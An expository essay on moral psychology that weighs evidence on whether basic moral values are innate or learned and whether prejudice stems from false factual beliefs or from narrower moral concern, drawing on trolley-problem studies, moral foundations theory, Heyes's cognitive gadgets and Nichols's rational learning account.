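# Innate or Learned Moral Values, and Whether Prejudice Rests on Factual Error

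## The two questions and how they connect

Moral psychology, the study of how people come to judge actions right or wrong, has two long-running disputes that bear on why those judgements differ so much from one person to the next. The first is whether people's basic values come from the biology of the species or whether each child learns them from experience and the surrounding culture. The second is whether prejudice rests on factual error. A man who wants to keep foreigners out of his town may apply the same moral criteria as his neighbours but believe false things about foreigners, or his hostility may have another source that better information would not affect.

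Both disputes depend on the distinction between basic and derived values. A basic value is something a person cares about for its own sake. A derived value is a moral view that follows from basic values together with beliefs about the facts. A mother who cares about her child's health and believes that vaccines are poison will think it wrong to vaccinate the child, while a mother with the same concern and the opposite belief will think it wrong not to. Writers on machine ethics call roughly the same pair "terminal" and "instrumental" values. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines Bob, who condemns abortion, perhaps because he wrongly believes that a fetus is aware of the outside world. Yudkowsky writes that correcting this belief might change Bob's instrumental values but not his terminal ones.

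Discussing prejudice requires two more terms. An out-group is a group that the person judging does not belong to, such as foreigners or the followers of another religion. A person's scope of concern is whose interests they count and how much weight they give them. Two people who both care about human welfare differ in scope if one gives a stranger's welfare full weight and the other gives it a tenth of that.

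### Ann, Ben and Carl

Suppose a town has to decide whether to let a group of newcomers settle there, and each resident's support follows one rule:

support = (weight on newcomers' welfare × benefit to newcomers) − believed harm to the town

The benefit is 10 and the true harm is 2. A resident with a positive score is in favour.

| | Weight | Believed harm | Score | Score with harm corrected to 2 |
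|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 2 | +8 | +8 |
| Ben | 1 | 15 | −5 | +8 |
| Carl | 0.1 | 15 | −14 | −1 |

Ben cares about the newcomers as much as Ann does, but he believes a story he has heard that they will do great damage. Carl believes the same story and also counts the newcomers' welfare at a tenth. If all three learn the true figure and accept it, Ben's score rises 13 points to +8, the same as Ann's. Carl's score also rises 13 points, but only to −1, so he still objects.

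We can test any such disagreement by equalising the beliefs and seeing how much of the difference remains. Ann and Ben start 13 points apart and end level, so their whole gap came from differing beliefs. Ann and Carl start 22 points apart and end 9 apart, so about two fifths of their gap did not come from beliefs about the size of the harm. A disagreement is fundamental if some of it would remain even if both sides agreed on all the non-moral facts and reasoned well.

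Votes alone are a poor guide to how much people care about the newcomers or what they believe about the facts. If Carl put the harm at 6, he would score −5, the same as Ben's original score, and a pollster could not tell the two men apart. If the true harm were only 0.5, a fully informed Carl would score +0.5 and vote with Ann, while caring about the newcomers no more than before. The effect of correcting an error also depends on which fact it concerns. If both men had put the benefit to the newcomers at 4 instead of 10, correcting that would raise Ben's score by 6 points but Carl's by only 0.6, because Carl multiplies the newcomers' benefit by 0.1.

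The test is harder to run outside arithmetic. Carl's low weight may itself rest on a belief, such as that the newcomers feel hardship less than his own people do. Yudkowsky allows that Bob's general rule about which beings count as ends in themselves might similarly come from confusion about consciousness, and that clearing up the confusion would change the terminal values Bob professes. A fair test therefore has to equalise the beliefs behind the weights as well, and Carl's 0.1 is basic only to the extent that it remains after that. Carl's values may also have shaped his beliefs, if he accepted the figure of 15 because it suited a dislike he already had.

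Three accounts of prejudice correspond to these possibilities. On the false-belief account, prejudiced people are like Ben. They share other people's moral criteria but differ because they hold false beliefs about out-groups. On the ill-will account, they are like Carl, and their prejudice consists in hostility, disregard or partiality, whatever they believe. On the justification account, the hostility comes first and people adopt false beliefs to excuse it, so someone who gives up one false belief may well adopt another.

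Onlookers are quick to assume the worst. Researchers writing in Scientific American examined about 5.8 million posts by 5,806 users of X from 2013 to 2021. Liberals and conservatives alike were more likely to use words such as "thief" and "murderer" when commenting on political posts than on other posts. A count of insults cannot show what the users thought about their opponents' basic values, but it suggests that many people like Ben are taken for something worse than Carl.

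### Four properties that people run together

Moral nativism is the view that the mind has innate content or structure specific to morality. *Intuitive ethics* (Haidt and Joseph, 2004) describes the nativist approach as holding that children who grow up in a reasonable environment will develop ideas of fairness, harm and respect for authority even if no adult teaches them. The learning view is that people acquire moral values through general learning, emotion and culture. Its defenders say that cultures are alike because they face similar problems. Every society has to divide resources, care for children and settle disputes, and many have found similar solutions. Neither side thinks the newborn mind is empty. According to the philosopher Fiona Cowie, whose analysis appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), one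 real dispute is whether the mind's learning equipment is special-purpose or general.

The word "innate" is ambiguous. The biologist Patrick Bateson counted at least six meanings in 1991, and by 2006 he and the philosopher Matteo Mameli had collected twenty-six candidate definitions, eight of which they thought had no obvious flaw. Here, an innate disposition, or hardware-level disposition, means a tendency that develops from the species' shared biology without anyone having to teach it. This is different from a universal trait (one that everyone or nearly everyone has), an unchangeable trait (one that neither evidence nor experience will shift), and a heritable trait. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences, on a scale from 0 to 1.

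The belief that water quenches thirst is universal, but people learn it. The same goes for the bacteria of the human gut, which everyone picks up after birth and a course of antibiotics can alter. For heritability without the rest, there is the earring. The philosopher Ned Block (1996), in *How Heritability Misleads about Race*, recalls the years when only women wore them. Whether a person had an earring then went closely with a chromosome, so the heritability was high, although no gene codes for earrings, and it fell when men took them up. A finger lost in an accident is gone for good, and the loss is neither innate nor universal nor heritable. (Nor did anyone learn it. Ariew's *Innateness* includes the reminder that people acquire cuts and scratches without learning them.)

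Innateness is easier to distinguish from the properties that often accompany it than to define directly. Having one head is innate, but the number of heads doesn't vary, so there is no heritability to measure. Grey-blue eyes are innate but far from universal. Innate tendencies can also be temporary. William James, who listed some forty human instincts in 1890, thought that most of them exist to give rise to habits and then fade away.

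Confusion over heritability is the most damaging, because twin studies measure heritability. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives two examples that show why heritability cannot measure innateness. Every trait has a heritability of zero in a population of clones, but a person's intelligence would not change from innate to acquired if they went to live among them. Giving all children equal schooling raises the heritability of IQ because it removes differences in environment, but it does not make anyone's IQ more innate.

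High heritability does not make a trait unchangeable either. Block accepts that IQ is about 60 per cent heritable within white populations, but he also reports that average IQ in the Netherlands rose by 21 points between 1952 and 1982. Even the differences between individuals can disappear. If a gene produces an enzyme that works only below a certain temperature, carriers and non-carriers who grow up somewhere warmer will show no difference.

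People confuse these properties without noticing. Paul Griffiths and colleagues gave non-experts descriptions of birdsong that varied in whether the song resisted environmental influence, whether all the birds shared it, and whether it served a purpose. Each feature by itself made people more likely to call the song innate. Joshua Knobe and Richard Samuels later found the same pattern in a fairly small sample of scientists, though people answered more systematically when the questionnaire prompted them to reflect. They also found that people were less willing to call a behaviour innate if it was morally bad. This tendency would incline people to think of kindness as inborn and cruelty as taught before they had looked at any evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports all of these findings.

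An innate moral value can vary between people. The variation can come from different genes, as with eye colour, or from the same genes in different environments. The water flea *Daphnia*, for example, grows armour only if it detects traces of predators while it develops. Haidt and Joseph describe something similar in human fears. People easily learn to fear snakes and spiders but hardly ever flowers, and cultures differ in how far they encourage the fears that come easily.

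A learned value can resist evidence. In another version of Yudkowsky's example, Bob grew up Christian and no longer accepts that influence as valid, but his upbringing still affects his judgment whenever he considers abortion, without his knowing it. So if evidence doesn't change Carl's 0.1, that doesn't show it was inborn.

### Why one answer does not settle the other

False beliefs could explain prejudice whether the shared criteria were inborn or taught. If the town's school taught every child equal concern for all, and the town's newspaper printed the figure of 15, the townspeople would all be like Ben, even though none of their morality was innate. The scores would be the same if the equal concern had come from evolution instead, because the test starts from the weights people have, however they acquired them.

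The lower weight Carl gives outsiders could also be either learned or innate. His parents may have taught him that outsiders count for less, or it may come from an evolved loyalty of the kind described in Edge's *Coalitional Instincts*, an essay on the psychology of groups. According to that essay, people earn membership in a group by signalling that they support it over its rivals, so they enjoy attacking and misrepresenting those rivals. False beliefs play a large part in this nativist position, but they result from the partiality rather than cause it.

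Some cases don't fit neatly into either account. Haidt and Joseph suggest that adults can teach racism by triggering innate reactions of disgust at a group's supposed dirtiness or anger at its supposed cheating. They note that Hitler used both against Jews. The accusation of cheating is a false belief and can in principle be corrected. It is much less clear whether the disgust would go away if the belief behind it did, and knowing whether the disgust is innate or learned would not settle this.

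### The combined thesis

People discussing machine ethics online often combine a particular answer about where moral values come from with a particular answer about prejudice. They hold that human beings share a moral architecture and differ mainly through mistaken beliefs and poor reasoning, so most people would reach the same moral judgements if they agreed on the facts and reasoned better. On this view, nearly everyone is an Ann or a Ben, and most people who seem to be Carls are Bens whose mistakes are deeper. The view matters in these discussions because some proposals would have a powerful AI act on what people would want if they knew more.

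The claim about architecture comes from biology, and Yudkowsky gives his version in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). A complex adaptation needs many genes working together, and a gene that depends on another brings little advantage until the other is common. If an adaptation needs six genes and each is independently present in a tenth of the population, only one individual in a million will have all six. Yudkowsky concludes that complex adaptations must be universal in a sexually reproducing species, apart from differences between the sexes, and that the remaining variation is comparatively minor. Commenters objected that selection can preserve variety, because some gene variants are an advantage only while they are rare. In *On Universality and Uniqueness*, an academic source for the idea, the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides try to reconcile a universal human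 nature with genetic individuality, treating both as products of evolution.

Even if the biological argument is sound, it falls well short of establishing the combined thesis. Two people can have the same machinery for caring about others but give others very different weight, and the calculation about six genes does not show that this weight must be 1 rather than 0.1. A reply under Yudkowsky's essay also grants that the principle does not hold for human ideas, which can change in many coordinated ways at once.

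The claim about mistaken beliefs has less evidence behind it. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky describes Bob and his opponent Sally, who each expect that most humans would agree with them if they knew the same facts and heard the same arguments. He advises against assuming there is nothing to argue about with a fellow human, though he concedes that some psychopaths might refuse a pill that would make them care about others. One commenter fairly asked how sure he was that most moral disagreement comes down to missing information, inability to work through it, or defects, and what data had persuaded him, since the essay contains none.

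People were still arguing about it in 2026. One forum post from that year was titled *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*. CEV stands for "coherent extrapolated volition", the best-known proposal about what people would want if they knew more. Another post, *many individual cevs are probably quite bad*, takes the opposite view, and one commenter on it guessed that about 1 per cent of people have more sadism than empathy. Such a person would have a weight below zero, and would vote against the newcomers even if he knew that they would do the town no harm.

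## The case that basic values are innate

Every theory of learning has to assume some mental equipment that the learner did not learn. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, base a general argument for nativism on this point. A mental procedure is either innate or the product of earlier procedures, and the same is true of those earlier ones. Since the chain can't run back forever, it must start with something innate. Tooby and Cosmides apply this argument to the claim that girls learn to behave like girls by watching their parents. Something must lead a girl to copy her mother more than her father, and they infer an innate mechanism specialised for that task.

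That inference goes too far. A girl who has often heard that she is a girl, like her mother, might need only a general habit of copying people who resemble her. The mind must have some innate machinery, but none of it has to be about right and wrong. To show that some of it is, nativists need evidence about moral judgement itself. Their most ambitious proposal uses a method from linguistics.

### A grammar of right and wrong

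English speakers can shorten "Frank is foolish" to "Frank's foolish", but they can't shorten "Frank is more foolish than Joe is" to "Frank is more foolish than Joe's". Young children get this right although nobody teaches them the rule. The linguist Noam Chomsky explained such facts by proposing an innate language faculty, a set of principles that limits which grammars a child will consider. Some principles are the same in every language. Others, called parameters, have a few possible settings, and the language the child hears determines which setting applies.

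In 1971 the philosopher John Rawls suggested that the sense of justice might resemble the sense of grammar. Susan Dwyer, John Mikhail and Marc Hauser later built a research programme on the comparison. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2006), in *Reviving Rawls' Linguistic Analogy*, liken moral knowledge to a baseball fielder's knowledge of how to catch a fly ball. The fielder runs to the right spot but can't describe the calculation that got him there.

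On their account, a moral judgement involves roughly three steps. The mind first breaks an event into parts: who acted, what they believed and intended, what they did, to whom, and with what result. It then works out how the parts fit together, in particular which results were the person's goal, which were means to it and which were side effects. Finally, it applies rules to this structure and judges the act forbidden, permissible or obligatory. All this happens outside awareness. On the strong version of the theory, it also happens before any emotion or conscious reasoning, so people feel outrage because they have judged an act wrong.

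Moral rules have to be abstract, because nobody could store a separate verdict for every possible event. They have slots for an agent, an intention, an act and a recipient, and the verdict depends on who fills which slot, just as "John kisses Mary" differs in meaning from "Mary kisses John". People think it is wrong for a mother to hit her three-year-old for no reason, but if the three-year-old hits his mother, they attribute it to frustration.

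In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail (2007) proposes two such rules, both familiar to lawyers. The prohibition of intentional battery forbids deliberately harming someone's body without their consent. The principle of double effect, in its usual form, makes an exception for a harmful act only if the act is not wrong in itself, the harm is a side effect and neither the goal nor the means, the good outweighs the harm, and there is no better option.

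Hauser and colleagues tested two nearly identical stories to which these rules apply differently. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for five men. Ned can flip a switch to send it round a loop of side track, where it would kill a heavy man whose body would slow it enough for the five to escape. Oscar has the same choice, except that a heavy object on the loop would slow the trolley, and the man it would kill is standing in front of the object.

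| | Ned | Oscar |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Throws a switch | Throws a switch |
| Goal | Save five men | Save five men |
| What slows the trolley | The man's body | The heavy object |
| The man's death | Part of the means | Side effect |
| Verdict under the two rules | Forbidden | Permissible |
| Participants who called it permissible | 55% | 72% |

If the man had stayed at home, Oscar's plan would still work and Ned's would fail. About 5,000 people, mostly from English-speaking countries, judged four such stories on a website, and the analysis used only the first story each person read. Their answers differed in the direction the rules predict. But more than half said Ned was allowed to do what the rules forbid, so most people do not seem to think that harming someone as a means is always forbidden.

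The other two stories suggest that the distinction between means and side effect explains only part of people's judgments. Denise can turn a trolley away from five people onto a track where it will kill one, and 89 per cent allowed it. Frank can save five only by shoving a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, and 11 per cent allowed that. Frank and Ned both use a man as a means, yet their figures differ by 44 points, more than half of the 78-point gap between Frank and Denise. Ned and Oscar, whose stories isolate the distinction, differ by only 17 points.

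The better evidence for unconscious rules comes from how people explain their judgments. Hauser and colleagues asked participants who had judged two cases differently to say why, and accepted any factual difference between the stories as an adequate reason. Only 30 per cent gave an adequate reason for judging Denise and Frank differently, and only 13 per cent did so for Ned and Oscar. Many said it was a gut feeling. If they had consciously applied a principle, more of them should have been able to name it.

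The theory also predicts that people who have trouble working out intentions will judge these cases differently. Hauser and colleagues tried the stories on about 80 people with a diagnosis of autism or Asperger's syndrome. Forty per cent allowed Frank to push the man, which fits the prediction. The group's judgements of Ned and Oscar did not reliably differ, but we can conclude little from this because, with so few participants, the study had only a 41 per cent chance of detecting the difference the researchers were looking for.

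### The poverty of the moral stimulus

Even if this grammar describes adults accurately, they might have learned it. The main argument that they did not also comes from Chomsky, who held that children end up knowing more about their language than they could have learned from the speech around them. Linguists call this the poverty of the stimulus. In the moral version, children judge acts using distinctions such as the one between intended and accidental harm, but the scolding and instruction they receive would also fit many simpler rules without those distinctions. Adults can't teach a rule they can't state, yet children arrive at much the same one, so nativists conclude that it is innate.

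The argument depends on children being sophisticated moral judges, and there is some evidence that they are. Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, the leading earlier theorists of moral development, thought that children judge acts by their consequences until about age nine. Hauser and colleagues describe a puppet show in which Punch shoves a box off the stage, believing Judy is inside, but she has already slipped out. Children up to about four assume that Punch knows what they know, so they see nothing wrong. Older children understand that he believes he is killing her. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) studied how people decide which of an act's effects the person intended. They found that both adults and preschoolers start with a presumption of innocence, assuming that the person intended the good effect.

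One dispute is over how much children have to learn. The philosopher Chandra Sripada objected to moral nativism because, as Mikhail reads him, children learn simple commands such as "share your toys" and need no innate help to do so. In *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* (2008), Mikhail replies that even young children's moral competence is far more complex than a list of such commands.

I think the weaker premise is the one about what evidence children can learn from. Parents who can't state a distinction may still show it all the time. They are angrier about a kick than about a stumble, and they tell a crying child that his brother didn't mean to do it. Children could likewise learn to presume good intentions by living among people who mostly mean well. The argument fails if ordinary statistical learning can extract the rule from such reactions. Hauser and colleagues themselves list as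 an open question whether a child's surroundings contain enough information.

One way to investigate whether basic values are innate is to compare how people acquire a first and a second morality. People learn a first language quickly and without lessons, but a second one slowly and with effort. If morality works the same way, an adult who moves abroad should have to memorise the new country's norms, while a child absorbs them. Hauser and colleagues wrote in a reply to their critics that nobody had systematically made this comparison.

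### The objection from general capacities

The philosophers Jesse Prinz and Ron Mallon doubt that any of this requires a part of the mind devoted to morality. Neither is hostile to the research, and Mallon's *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy inside and out* calls the study of our innate moral endowment a plausible and worthwhile programme. But people often work out causes and intentions for reasons unrelated to ethics. For example, they can distinguish between playing loud music to attract guests and playing it for pleasure while foreseeing that guests will come. These general abilities, combined with ordinary emotions, might produce the same moral judgements without any special rules.

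In *Is Morality Innate*, Prinz (2007) challenges a tradition that goes back to the Enlightenment, when Francis Hutcheson held that concern for good and evil is as natural as feeling pleasure and pain. Prinz holds that moral judgements consist of emotions. To judge that stealing is wrong is to have a sentiment about it, meaning a disposition to feel various emotions when it happens. He and Mallon also point to psychopaths and to patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that links emotion to decisions. If the brain had a moral organ, some injuries should impair moral judgement alone, but neither group shows this pattern.

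Hauser, Young and Cushman, in *On Misreading the Linguistic Analogy*, reply that they never thought the inputs were specific to morality, only the rules that combine them into a verdict. The inputs to language are not specific to it either. Newborns less than 48 hours old showed no preference for human speech over rhesus monkey calls, which suggests that the early stages of hearing speech use general machinery. The three also argue that a disposition to feel anger at some acts and not others must have some basis for telling the acts apart. They say that what Prinz calls a sentiment is therefore what they call the moral faculty.

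Hauser and colleagues reply that earlier researchers gave the patients the wrong tests. Some had scored the reasons patients gave for their judgements, and others had asked them to tell moral rules from conventions. In new work, six patients with damage to the ventromedial region were more willing than other people to endorse acts such as throwing a man off a bridge to save five. They answered like everyone else on non-moral questions and on moral dilemmas with less emotional content. Hauser and colleagues therefore accept that emotion may help to shape the inputs to moral judgement, which brings their view somewhat closer to Prinz's.

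Mallon also warned that rules can match people's judgements without being the rules in their heads. In response, Hauser and colleagues describe a study of about 300 people that used pairs of dilemmas to test three principles.

| Harm is worse if... | Participants who gave this distinction as their reason |
|---|---|
| someone causes it by acting than by failing to act | 80% |
| it involves physical contact with the victim | 60% |
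| it is a means to a goal than if it is a foreseen side effect | 30% |

The participants' judgements fitted the principles in 17 of the 18 pairs. But Hauser and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether the principles belong to a moral faculty or to the general systems that supply its input. If people see actions as stronger causes than omissions in every setting, even a billiard game, then the first principle would come from how they think about causes, and a moral faculty wouldn't be needed to explain it. The obvious test is to look for the same three patterns in non-moral judgements, which Hauser and colleagues leave for future research.

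If Prinz and Mallon are right, moral nativism as defined here is false, because it requires something innate that is specific to morality. Basic values could still be partly innate. A child born ready to feel sympathy and resentment already cares about some things for their own sake, even if those feelings serve many other purposes.

### Prepared to learn

Haidt and Joseph offer a weaker nativism that doesn't depend on unconscious legal rules. People learn to fear snakes far more easily than flowers, and Haidt and Joseph extend this idea, which they call "preparedness", to approval and disapproval. In their view, a small set of quick emotional reactions to certain social situations is innate, and children build their values on those reactions with a great deal of help from the people around them.

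Haidt and Joseph looked for innate moral reactions by comparing five works on human universals, cultural differences and the social life of other primates. Concerns about suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. They added purity, which they trace to the dangers of infection. Many traditional moral codes have purity rules about food, sex and the handling of corpses. They argue that these reactions are innate partly on evolutionary grounds. Mothers who noticed their children's distress raised more surviving offspring, and animals that resented cheats could gain from cooperating with non-relatives.

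Each reaction has a proper domain, the situations it evolved for, and an actual domain, everything that now sets it off. Compassion's proper domain includes the sight of one's own child in distress, and its actual domain also includes starving strangers on television, baby seals and a dog that mopes when its owner leaves. Much of culture's influence on morality comes from widening or narrowing the actual domain. Culture also determines how much weight each concern gets and what the virtues built on it mean. Loyalty, for example, draws on reciprocity when it is owed to friends and on hierarchy when it is owed to a general.

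The virtue of kindness takes more than a flash of sympathy, but teaching it depends on sympathy. A parent who tells a story about a cruel giant relies on the child to feel sorry for the victim, and uses that feeling to teach kindness. Haidt and Joseph therefore expect some virtues, such as "love all people equally" or deference to those who are smaller, younger or weaker, to be much harder to teach than others. If they are right, it takes more teaching to produce someone like Ann, who gives newcomers' interests full weight, than someone who favours his own group.

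This became moral foundations theory, which Haidt describes as the view that each culture builds its own virtues on five innate psychological systems. In 2004 he and Joseph had suggested an "ingroup" system as the best candidate for the fifth. It would have evolved to track the boundaries of a group of relatives living together, and would now respond to nations, ethnic groups and sports teams. Rottman and Young (2015) compare such systems to taste receptors that culture can adjust only within a limited range. In the moral grammar theory, culture also works within limits, but it does so by changing the settings of a rule. Hauser and colleagues give the example that some cultures have expected an adulterous wife's relatives to kill her, while others have left the killing to her husband.

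The evidence for this weaker view is suggestive at best. The recurrence of three concerns in five books fits the learning view just as well, because that view also predicts that cultures will resemble one another. Haidt and Joseph's interviews with American college students are better evidence. The students felt disgust at a story about someone eating a dead pet dog, and struggled to justify their disgust because their culture no longer had a purity-based morality to appeal to. The reaction seems to have survived without the teaching, but the students grew up in families that don't eat dogs and could have picked up the disgust at home without hearing a reason for it.

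### The argument for psychological unity

Another argument is based on genetics rather than data about moral judgement. Yudkowsky's *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* gives the example of six genes, each present in a tenth of the population. If one of them depends on the other five, it helps only one in 100,000 of its carriers, so natural selection can hardly favour it. If each of the other five is present in 99 per cent of people, it helps about 95 per cent of its carriers and can spread. Complex adaptations therefore evolve one gene at a time, with each new gene relying on others that are already common. By the time an adaptation has many parts, nearly everyone has all of them.

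Sexual reproduction also breaks up any rare combination of genes. If a woman has a single copy of each of the six genes and they are inherited independently, the chance that she passes all six to a particular child is 1 in 64. One commenter objected that a gene can spread before its partners are nearly universal, since a partner found in 20 per cent of people cuts the advantage to a fifth but doesn't eliminate it. That seems right, and it makes Yudkowsky's version too strict, but reproduction still breaks up a many-gene design that only a minority has.

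Tooby and Cosmides, who made the argument in 1990, compare the body to a car engine. An engine still runs if its radiator hose is a different colour or one part changes slightly, but a radical change to one part stops it unless the other parts change to match. Similarly, no two stomachs are exactly alike in size and shape, but everyone's stomach has the same basic design. Tooby and Cosmides expect the same of the mind, because tasks such as seeing objects or cooperating with others also need many parts that work together.

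They also apply this to differences between peoples. According to the figures they cite, about 85 per cent of human genetic variation lies within local groups, 8 per cent between tribes or nations of the same "race" and 7 per cent between "races". Human groups differ in how common particular genes are, but they don't have separate sets of genes. This counts against the idea that one people has a complex moral faculty that another lacks.

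The argument still allows for people who behave very differently. A female ant becomes a queen or a worker depending on her diet, so the same genes can produce two quite different animals. Tooby and Cosmides think people could likewise all inherit the capacity for two social strategies, with circumstances determining which one each person develops. They concede that a single gene could also determine this. Yudkowsky makes an exception to the shared design for mutations that disable a whole adaptation, so a few people could lack ordinary sympathy.

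Differences in strength are more common. Tooby and Cosmides imagine that everyone has the same complex mechanism for aggression but that its trigger point varies genetically, so that some people have a "shorter fuse". The trigger point would then be heritable, even though the mechanism would have zero heritability. Concern for others could vary in the same way. Kaj Sotala's reply to Yudkowsky, *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010), cites a book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending, who agree that humans have probably not had time to evolve new complex adaptations since leaving their ancestral environment but argue that minor ones can spread quickly and have powerful effects.

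The biological argument applies only to complex adaptations, and nobody has shown that moral judgement is one. If moral judgement comes from general capacities instead, as Prinz and Mallon suspect, then everyone shares those capacities, but people could use them to learn quite different values.

Even if all humans shared the same moral machinery and rules, that would not settle who counts morally. A rule against harming people as a means doesn't specify whom it protects. A compassion system that evolved for one's own children needs some cue to extend to other people's children, and an ingroup system would restrict that extension in everyone.

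## The case that basic values are learned

If children need an outside cue to learn whose interests count, they may learn the rest of their morality from outside too. Defenders of the learning view accept that people are born with emotions, a liking for company and a great capacity to learn, but deny that any of these evolved for making moral judgements.

Prinz thinks human morality is a by-product of abilities that evolved for other purposes, and he compares it to the tricks of performing animals. A pigeon can learn to play a toy piano because it repeats whatever earns it a reward. Fleas in a flea circus appear to play catch because their trainer has coated the ball in a chemical they dislike, and each flea that touches it flings it away. Neither animal has an instinct for its act. The pigeon uses a general ability to learn, and the fleas use a reaction that evolved for something else.

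### Training the emotions

On Prinz's account, holding a moral rule requires two emotional tendencies. Someone who thinks stealing is wrong tends to feel guilty or ashamed if he steals, and angry or contemptuous if somebody else does. A man may feel disgust when a friend accidentally cuts her finger open, but he wouldn't feel ashamed of cutting his own, so his disgust isn't moral. People with mature moral feelings also react to wrongs that don't affect them, and they get angry with a thief for showing no remorse as well as for stealing.

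A society can build these tendencies out of emotions that have other uses. Rotting meat and bodily fluids disgust people without any teaching. If a society comes to condemn spitting or eating insects, it can create a purity rule by pointing out how those acts resemble things that already disgust people, and by teaching its members to blame themselves and others for doing them. Haidt and Joseph explain such rules by an innate concern with purity, but Prinz argues that ordinary disgust and some training are enough to explain them.

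Prinz treats incest in the same way. People may have an inborn reluctance to have sex with close relatives, but a reluctance isn't a moral rule. Someone who accidentally eats mouldy bread is disgusted but not ashamed, and doesn't condemn other people for eating it. To turn the reluctance into a taboo, a society has to punish offenders and condition them to feel ashamed.

Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they heard an arbitrary word, such as "often". They judged characters in a story more harshly when it contained the word, and condemned even some characters whom other participants had described positively. This supports Prinz's claim that feelings matter to moral judgement, but it doesn't show whether the feelings people normally have about theft or cruelty came from training.

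Sympathy is harder for Prinz to explain as a result of training. He suggests that other people's distress upsets us partly because it signals danger, as the sight of a snake does. But he also allows that people may be biologically prone to care about each other, and that rules against harm develop from this tendency. If so, at least one basic value is innate, because caring about someone means wanting them to do well for their own sake. Culture would then determine the rules and whom they protect.

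### Learning from people and learning about them

Heyes (2019), in *Is morality a gadget?*, doubts that even the basic emotional responses underlying sympathy are innate. Most researchers think that people inherit a tendency to feel the emotions they see in others. Newborns, for example, cry when they hear crying, but they cry more at recordings of their own cries than at another newborn's, which is odd if the response evolved as concern for others. Heyes suggests that babies learn to link the sound of crying with distress because they hear themselves cry when they are distressed.

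She also cites a 1982 experiment in which adults grimaced while seeing someone smile, or smiled while seeing someone grimace. After sixteen trials, they were more likely than other people to grimace at a smile and smile at a grimace. Heyes thinks this is very little training to overcome an inherited mechanism. That is reasonable, but nobody knows how much training it should take, and an innate response can still be easy to change.

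Her larger proposal concerns cognitive gadgets, her term for mental abilities that children build from older, genetically inherited parts through contact with other people. Cultures pass on different versions, and the versions that work best tend to survive. Reading is the clearest case, since people read with great skill although writing is too recent for a reading instinct to have evolved. If morality is also a gadget, it could be well suited to living in groups without natural selection having built it into the genes.

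To find out, researchers would have to distinguish between learning *from* other people and learning *about* them. A child learns to recognise faces by looking at people, whether or not they can recognise faces themselves, so she is learning about them but not from them. To learn to read aloud, however, she has to learn from people who can already read. Only learning from others lets a culture hand down a morality and gradually change it.

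The same behaviour can come from learning about people or learning from them. Suppose a child in a Hindu family learns to bow to her elders. She might watch who bows to whom and guess that people bow to anyone bigger, then revise the guess when she sees a large man bow to a small old woman. That is mostly learning about people, and it would work even if everyone she watched was bowing out of habit. She might also notice that her grandparents look pleased when she bows and hurt when she doesn't. If they react that way because they hold the norm, she is learning it from them. They don't have to intend to teach her, and Heyes says that morality can "leak" from one person to another.

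Parents can influence the scope of their children's moral concern without meaning to. Lisa Chalik and Marjorie Rhodes recorded parents talking with their children over a picture book. The parents were as likely to say that people should help members of another group as members of their own. But they mentioned fairness more often when explaining why members of the same group should be helped and not harmed. A child could infer from this that fairness is owed mainly to her own group, although no parent said so and most were probably unaware of the difference.

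Trained behavior can also continue after the trainer is gone. Mark Ho and colleagues discuss a father who wants his daughter to share her toys, so he praises her when she shares and punishes her when she doesn't. They argue that a child who cared only about the praise would stop sharing once he was no longer around, so the daughter must be interpreting his reactions as messages about what is right. Heyes replies that rats and pigeons, which presumably don't interpret rewards this way, often keep doing what used to earn them a reward. They persist for longer if the reward came only some of the time, as praise would from a father who isn't always there.

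Anything that regularly accompanies a reward can become rewarding itself. The girl may come to enjoy her playmates' eagerness when she hands over a toy, even if her father never hears about it. She would then like sharing for its own sake, though she first did it for his approval. A basic value could be learned in this way. Heyes concedes that a habit of sharing toys is not yet a general rule about sharing.

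She spent about a year reading moral psychology to find out whether morality is a gadget, and says she failed. One obstacle is that computer models and laboratory experiments show how children *could* learn morality, but few researchers have recorded what children see and hear at home.

### Inferring a rule from a few examples

Conditioning explains habits better than it explains the fine distinctions in adult morality, such as the one between causing harm and allowing it. The philosopher Shaun Nichols points out that parents generally tell children the rules instead of conditioning them. But parents rarely say how far a rule extends. In what is called the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, nativists argue that children hear too little to learn the distinctions and so must have them already. Nichols replies that children can learn a lot from the examples they don't hear.

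In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues rely on the "size principle", which other researchers had used to explain how children learn words. May (2023) illustrates it with dice in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*. A friend has dice with six to ten sides. She picks one at random, rolls it twelve times and never gets more than a five. Any of the dice could produce this run, but it would be a remarkable coincidence with the ten-sided one. The six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to produce it.

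The same comparison works for moral rules. If a rule forbids "size" kinds of act, each equally likely to come up as an example, the probability of a particular set of n examples is (1/size)^n. Suppose a narrow rule forbids four ways of breaking a toy, and a broad rule forbids those four plus four ways of letting a toy get broken, such as leaving it where the dog will chew it. A child hears three rebukes, all for breaking something.

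| | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of act covered | 4 | 8 |
| Probability of the three examples | (1/4)³ = 1/64 | (1/8)³ = 1/512 |

The examples fit both rules, but they favour the narrow one by 8 to 1. If the child started with no preference between the rules, she should now be about 89 per cent confident that the rule covers only breaking things, although nobody has told her that letting them get broken is allowed. Two more rebukes of the same kind would raise the odds to 32 to 1.

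Nichols explains the distinction between means and side effects similarly. The results people intend are a subset of the results they foresee. A child who hears rebukes only for making a classmate cry on purpose should infer a rule against doing that, not a wider rule that also covers making him cry as a side effect. She could then judge Ned and Oscar differently without an innate rule about means.

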